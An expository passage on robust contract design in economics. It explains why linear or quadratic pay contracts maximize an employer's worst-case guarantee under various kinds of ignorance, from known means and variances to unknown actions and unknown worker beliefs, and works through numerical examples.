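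Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Contracting under Distributional Uncertainty*, proved a related result for an employer who knows that every action can produce every possible reward. This rules out all-or-nothing distributions, but a contract that pays a constant plus a non-negative share of the reward is still optimal if costs rise at an increasing rate with the expected reward. In the distributions they use, a costlier action makes the lowest reward less likely but leaves the relative odds of all the other rewards unchanged. When the lowest reward is zero, the chance of a positive reward is therefore proportional to the mean, so the expected payment under any contract is linear in the mean.

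Li and Wang also give an example with upper limits on the variances, but it is weak because a flat wage of 0.25 already gives the employer the largest surplus that any action can create, so no contract could do better under any distribution.

### What is known about the general problem

A quadratic contract can avoid the awkward shape of *x*(10 − *x*)/32. In another example from Li and Wang, the possible rewards are 0.5, 1, 2 and 2.5. One action costs 0.2 and has mean 0.8, the other costs 1.5 and has mean 2.2, and both have a variance of 0.21. The best affine contract with a non-negative share guarantees the employer 0.62. The contract 0.262*x*² + 0.143*x* − 0.137 has payments that rise with the reward, and it guarantees the employer 0.699, almost all of the largest surplus of 0.70.

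Whether payments should curve up or down depends on the ratio of the average of *x*² to the average of *x* under each action. This ratio equals the mean plus the *index of dispersion*, the variance divided by the mean. In Li and Wang's example, the ratio is 2.3 for the costlier action and 1.1 for the cheaper one, so a payment that grows with *x*² favours the costlier action more strongly than a share does. In the example with actions A and B, the ratio is 5.2 for the costlier action and 8 for the free one, so the employer does better by subtracting a multiple of *x*².

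The index of dispersion also appears in *Salesforce Compensation and Two‐Sided Ambiguity* (Li and Kirshner, 2021), where a firm and a sales agent both have limited information about demand and both judge by the worst case. Because the full problem is too complex, Li and Kirshner consider only "distribution-free" contracts, and find that the index determines whether the best of these is linear or quadratic. Unlike their sales agent, the worker in the problem above knows the true distributions. In *Robust Moral Hazard with Distributional Ambiguity* (Li, 2020), an entrepreneur and an investor also both plan for the worst. Li uses the shadow prices of the mean and variance to characterise the best contract and to improve on ordinary debt.

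A linear contract can still be best when more than the means is known. Yu and Kong (2020), in *Robust Contract Designs*, assume that the parameters of the output distribution lie in an ellipsoid, and require that the worker prefer the intended action for every set of parameters in it. If the worker cares only about average pay, the best contract is a base payment plus a fixed share of output.

The general problem appears to be unsolved when the employer knows the mean and variance of every action and the worker knows the distributions. The argument used for actions A and B extends to some other cases, but it requires a middle reward *m* such that every action's mean and variance match those of some distribution on 0, *m* and *X*. An employer facing those distributions chooses only three payments, and some quadratic passes through the best three. If that quadratic is nonnegative at every possible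 reward, it is max-min optimal.

Either condition can fail. For instance, if the best three payments are all zero except the one for *X*, the quadratic is negative between 0 and *m*, which limited liability forbids. In the pricing problem, the seller could replace the negative part of the quadratic with zero and still have an optimal lottery. If an employer did the same, the worker's expected pay would change by an amount that depends on the unknown distribution, so the worker might choose a different action.

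## Linear contracts under other kinds of ignorance

An employer who knows only expected rewards should pay a share of the reward, but the proof assumes that the employer can list everything the worker might do. In the earlier example, the worker's three actions bring in 2, 6 and 8 on average, at costs of 0, 1 and 2.5, and a share of 25% guaranteed the employer 4.5. Suppose the worker also has a fourth action that the employer never thought of, which costs nothing and brings in 2.01. At 25%, the worker earns slightly more from this action than from any other, so the worker takes it. The employer keeps 1.51, less than the 2 it would keep by paying nothing.

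Carroll studied an employer who knows the cost and full reward distribution of some of the worker's possible actions, but doesn't know what other actions the worker has, if any. The worker knows all of them, and there is no restriction on what the unknown ones could be. Payments cannot be negative, and the lowest possible reward is zero. Carroll proved that if the employer must choose a single contract, some linear contract again has the highest guarantee, though usually with a different share.

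### What one known action guarantees

The guarantee rests on the fact that extra options cannot make the worker worse off. Suppose the employer pays a share *α* and knows of an action with mean reward *R* and cost *c*. The worker can get *αR* − *c* from it, so any action the worker prefers must pay at least that much on average. For each unit the worker receives, the employer keeps (1 − *α*)/*α* units. The employer therefore keeps at least

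$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,(\alpha R - c) \;=\; (1-\alpha)\left(R - \frac{c}{\alpha}\right)$$

If this is the employer's best known action at that share, nature can push the payoff down to this level by adding a free action that pays the worker a hair more than *αR* − *c*. The best share and its guarantee are

$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{c}{R}}, \qquad \text{guarantee} = \left(\sqrt{R} - \sqrt{c}\right)^2$$

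An employer who knows several actions calculates the guarantee for each and chooses the contract with the largest. The guarantees for the three actions above are 2, 2.10 and 1.56, so the employer should pay a share of √(1/6), or about 41%.

The 41% share is well above the 25% that was enough when the employer knew every action. Anything beyond the point where the worker switched actions was wasted in that case, but a larger share now also makes unknown actions less harmful. A free alternative has to bring in only a little more than 2 to tempt a worker on 25%, but more than 3.55 to tempt one on 41%.

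### Why no other single contract guarantees more

Carroll's proof takes an arbitrary contract and finds the straight line that determines its guarantee. Suppose the possible rewards are 0, 5 and 10, the three known actions yield only 0 or 10, and the contract pays 3 for a reward of 5 and 4 for a reward of 10. The worker can secure 1.4 from the second action, which pays 2.4 on average and costs 1. The worst case for the employer is an additional free action that yields 5 about 47% of the time and 0 otherwise. It brings in 2.33 on average, of which the worker gets 1.4 and the employer keeps 0.93.

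This figure follows because the employer keeps at least two-thirds as much as it pays the worker, whatever the reward. It keeps 2 and pays 3 when the reward is 5, and keeps 6 and pays 4 when the reward is 10. On average, then, it keeps at least two-thirds of 1.4. The bound for each reward is exact at 0 and 5 but has slack at 10. The employer can remove the slack by paying 6 for a reward of 10, which gives the worker a 60% share of every reward. It still keeps two-thirds as much as it pays, but the worker can now secure 2.6, so paying more raises the employer's guarantee to 1.73.

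The general proof has the same steps. Leaving aside the contract that pays nothing, and contracts that do worse than it or guarantee nothing, Carroll shows that for any contract *w* there are numbers *κ* and *λ* > 0 such that

$$y - w(y) \;\ge\; \kappa + \lambda\,w(y) \quad \text{for every reward } y$$

and the guarantee is exactly *κ* + *λV*, where *V* is what the worker can secure from the known actions. Replacing *w* with the contract that makes this an equality never lowers a payment, so *V* cannot fall and neither can the guarantee. The new contract is affine, and the employer can drop its constant as before.

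The guarantees are the same whether Nature can add many unknown actions or only one. But that one action has to be unrestricted, and the proof fails if the employer knows that any unknown action must resemble a known one.

Free actions with large rewards sound far-fetched, but Carroll shows that a linear contract can still be best when the employer rules some of them out. This holds if the employer knows a minimum cost for each level of expected reward and this minimum is a convex function. The minimum may also depend on the variance, for instance if a high average costs more to produce reliably than erratically. The best contract can then be quadratic in the reward, as it could be for an employer who knew the variances. If the worker might gain a great deal from harmful actions, such as stealing the output, no contract guarantees the employer anything, so the approach doesn't help.

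### Drawing the share at random

Ashwin Kambhampati found in 2023 that the employer in Carroll's model can do better by choosing at random between two linear contracts, as long as the best single contract pays the worker something. Randomizing helps because an action that is bad for the employer at one share may be harmless at another. The worst action for a share of 41% costs the worker nothing and brings in about 3.55. A worker on 25% would take it too, and the employer would then keep 2.66, far more than the 1.5 guaranteed at that share. The available actions are fixed before the draw, so including the worst one for one share also affects the outcome at the other.

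Choosing a contract at random does not help an employer who knows every action's expected reward. If every action yields only zero or the top reward, no contract earns more than the best linear contract guarantees, so the same worst case applies whichever contract the employer draws.

*Optimal Robust Contract Design* gives the best random contract in closed form. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) combines that work with an independent derivation of the same formula. It first shows that the employer can replace each contract in a finite lottery with a linear one, keeping the probabilities, without lowering the guarantee. The only remaining step is to find the distribution of the share.

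Write *e*(*α*) for the expected reward of the action the worker takes at share *α*, and *U*₀(*α*) for what the worker can secure from the known actions. As the share rises, the worker's payoff climbs at the rate *e*(*α*), just as it did along the upper envelope. It starts at zero or below, so the area under *e* up to any share must be at least *U*₀ there. The employer keeps (1 − *α*)*e*(*α*). If it draws the share from 0 to *α*\* with a density proportional to 1/(1 − *α*), the factor 1 − *α* cancels:

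$$\int_0^{\alpha^*} (1-\alpha)\,e(\alpha)\,\frac{d\alpha}{K(1-\alpha)} \;=\; \frac{1}{K}\int_0^{\alpha^*} e(\alpha)\,d\alpha \;\ge\; \frac{U_0(\alpha^*)}{K}, \qquad K = -\ln(1-\alpha^*)$$

The employer picks the *α*\* that makes the right-hand side largest. In the example, *α*\* is about 52% and the guarantee is 2.89. Nature's best reply is a set of actions from which the employer earns 2.89 at every share in the range, so the game has a saddle point once the employer can randomise. Letting the worker choose from a menu of contracts would not raise the guarantee.

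The table shows what each contract earns if the employer's list is complete, and what it guarantees if the list may be incomplete.

| Contract | List complete | Other actions possible |
|---|---|---|
| No pay | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Share of 25% | 4.50 | 1.50 |
| Share of 41% | 3.55 | 2.10 |
| Random share, 0 to 52% | 2.89 | 2.89 |

When the employer knows just one action, the problem is equivalent to selling to one buyer. The fraction the employer keeps acts as the price, and the reward the worker brings in acts as demand. The guarantees are exactly those of a seller who knows that the buyer's value averages *R* − *c* and never exceeds *R*. With a reward of 1 and a cost of 1/4, the best single share guarantees 0.25 and the best lottery 0.382, the same figures as for the buyer with mean 3/4 and cap 1. With a reward of 100 and a cost of 90, the best single share guarantees 0.26 and the best lottery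 2.05. The ratio of the lottery's guarantee to the single share's grows without limit as the cost approaches the reward.

Randomising can help even when the best single contract pays nothing. This is true for the salesperson who brings in 10,000 by coasting, or 30,000 by working hard at a cost of 8,000. If the salesperson may have other actions that the employer doesn't know about, the 40% commission guarantees the employer only 6,000, and no single contract guarantees more than the 10,000 from paying nothing. Drawing the commission at random, up to a maximum of about 63%, guarantees roughly 10,960. The salesperson also gains, because the drawn commission is almost certain to be above zero.

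As with random prices, the benefit disappears if nature moves after the draw. The lottery in the table would then guarantee only 1.89, less than a fixed share of 41% guarantees. Kambhampati and colleagues find it reasonable to assume that a draw made just before the offer cannot change what the worker is able to do. That seems right for a worker whose methods are settled, but less convincing for one who looks for new methods after learning the share, since a worker offered 50% may search in different places from one offered 5%.

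They also argue that the employer does not need to commit to the draw, because every share in the range earns the same against nature's set of actions. But as with the price lottery, the employer does not know that it faces that set. If it draws 10%, which guarantees only 1.8 by itself, it may want to switch to 41%.

### A worker whose beliefs are unknown

*Simple Incentives and Diverse Beliefs* (Rosenthal, 2025) drops the earlier assumption that the worker knows the true distributions. The employer and the worker agree on the cost and average output of each level of effort, but the worker has a private view of how output varies around the average. The employer has its own view, which it uses to forecast output and pay. It wants the highest forecast payoff it can guarantee whatever the worker believes.

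Rosenthal proved that the best contract has the form

$$w(y) = \max(\alpha y + \beta,\ 0)$$

When *β* is negative, this pays nothing up to a threshold and a fixed share of everything above it. In one of Rosenthal's examples, output can be anything from 0 to 160. Low, medium and high effort cost the worker 0, 5 and 20, and the employer is sure that they produce 40, 80 and 120. A plain share of output must be at least 15/40, or 37.5%, to make high effort worthwhile, and the employer then keeps 75. The employer does better by giving the worker only the output above 80.

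Low effort looks most attractive to a worker who thinks it yields 160 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, which makes the bonus worth 20. High effort looks least attractive to a worker who expects it to yield exactly 120, which makes the bonus worth 40, or 20 after the cost of effort. Low effort is therefore never strictly better for the worker than high effort, and the worker can choose high effort when the two tie. Some workers may prefer medium effort, but the employer expects to keep 80 either way, since medium effort produces 80 with no bonus and high effort produces 120 with a bonus of 40.

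This contract would be a poor choice for an employer who knows the same averages but not the true distributions. If medium effort really yielded 160 half the time and nothing otherwise, the worker would choose it, and the employer would pay an average bonus of 40 out of an average output of 80.

| Contract | Guarantee, worker's beliefs unknown | Guarantee, true distributions unknown |
|---|---|---|
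| 37.5% of output | 75 | 75 |
| All output above 80 | 80 | 40 |

In Rosenthal's model, nature's choice affects only what the worker does, whereas when the true distributions are unknown it also determines what the employer pays. The employer in Rosenthal's model can therefore use a nonlinear contract to save on pay, as long as the worker's possible misjudgements do not lead to an action that costs the employer more than the saving. Unlike in Carroll's model, the employer also does not have to worry that the worker will find a gamble that triggers the bonus with little effort.

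A plain share is again the best contract when output can vary more widely. If output could reach 250 in the same example, a worker might believe that low effort gives a 16% chance of the maximum. The bonus would then be worth 27.2 to the worker even with low effort, and the employer might get only 40. Rosenthal shows that the 37.5% share is the best contract in this case, and that neither a lottery over contracts nor a menu improves on it. Under some further conditions, a share is still best when the employer is also unsure what the worker believes about the averages.

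### Which ignorance is realistic?

Economists had derived linear contracts in other ways before these models. Hurwicz and Shapiro did so in 1978 by evaluating contracts by their worst-case ratio and assuming that effort has a quadratic cost. In Peter Diamond's 1998 model, a worker chooses high or low effort and can then choose any distribution with the resulting mean at no extra cost. A linear contract is optimal in that model without any worst-case reasoning, but according to Carroll, so are many other contracts.

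The newer models are motivated by a shared objection to the textbook solution, in which pay depends on how much likelier a result is under the action the employer wants than under the alternatives. Carroll observes in a survey that real contracts do not set pay this way, and argues that a model meant to explain or improve them should reflect what an employer could plausibly know.

Dütting and colleagues accept the complaint but find Carroll's version of partial knowledge odd, because the employer knows some actions in full detail and others not at all. They consider it more natural for the employer to know only the cost and expected reward of every action. Carroll defends the assumption by arguing that people know how to assess the physical events behind a familiar action's risks, whereas the set of everything a worker might do is too abstract to assign probabilities to. Carroll also doesn't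 insist on reading the model literally. Dütting and colleagues report that Carroll sees the main contribution as a formal account of how a linear contract can guarantee a payoff from very little information.

Carroll's assumption requires less knowledge than it seems to. To calculate the guarantee of 2.10, the employer needs only the mean and cost of one action. The detailed distributions matter only for comparing a share with other contracts. The moment theorem requires less detail about each action but a complete list of actions, and a single omission can be expensive, as the free action worth 2.01 showed. When an employer cannot watch the work, a complete list seems harder to get than detail about each action. Such a list may be realistic for a shop assistant with a few known duties, but hardly for a fund manager.

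The two kinds of ignorance can be combined. Suppose the employer knows only the means and costs of some actions, and nothing about any others. Carroll's theorem implies that no contract guarantees more than the best share, whatever the distributions of the known actions are. That share and its guarantee depend only on means and costs, so the employer should pay Carroll's share, 41% in the example, even without knowing any distribution.

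The models differ mainly in the size of the share. Many applied papers assume that the employer knows every action and allow only linear contracts, to keep the mathematics simple. Carroll warns that the robustness result does not justify this practice, because the best share for an employer who knows every action is generally not the one with the best guarantee against unknown actions.
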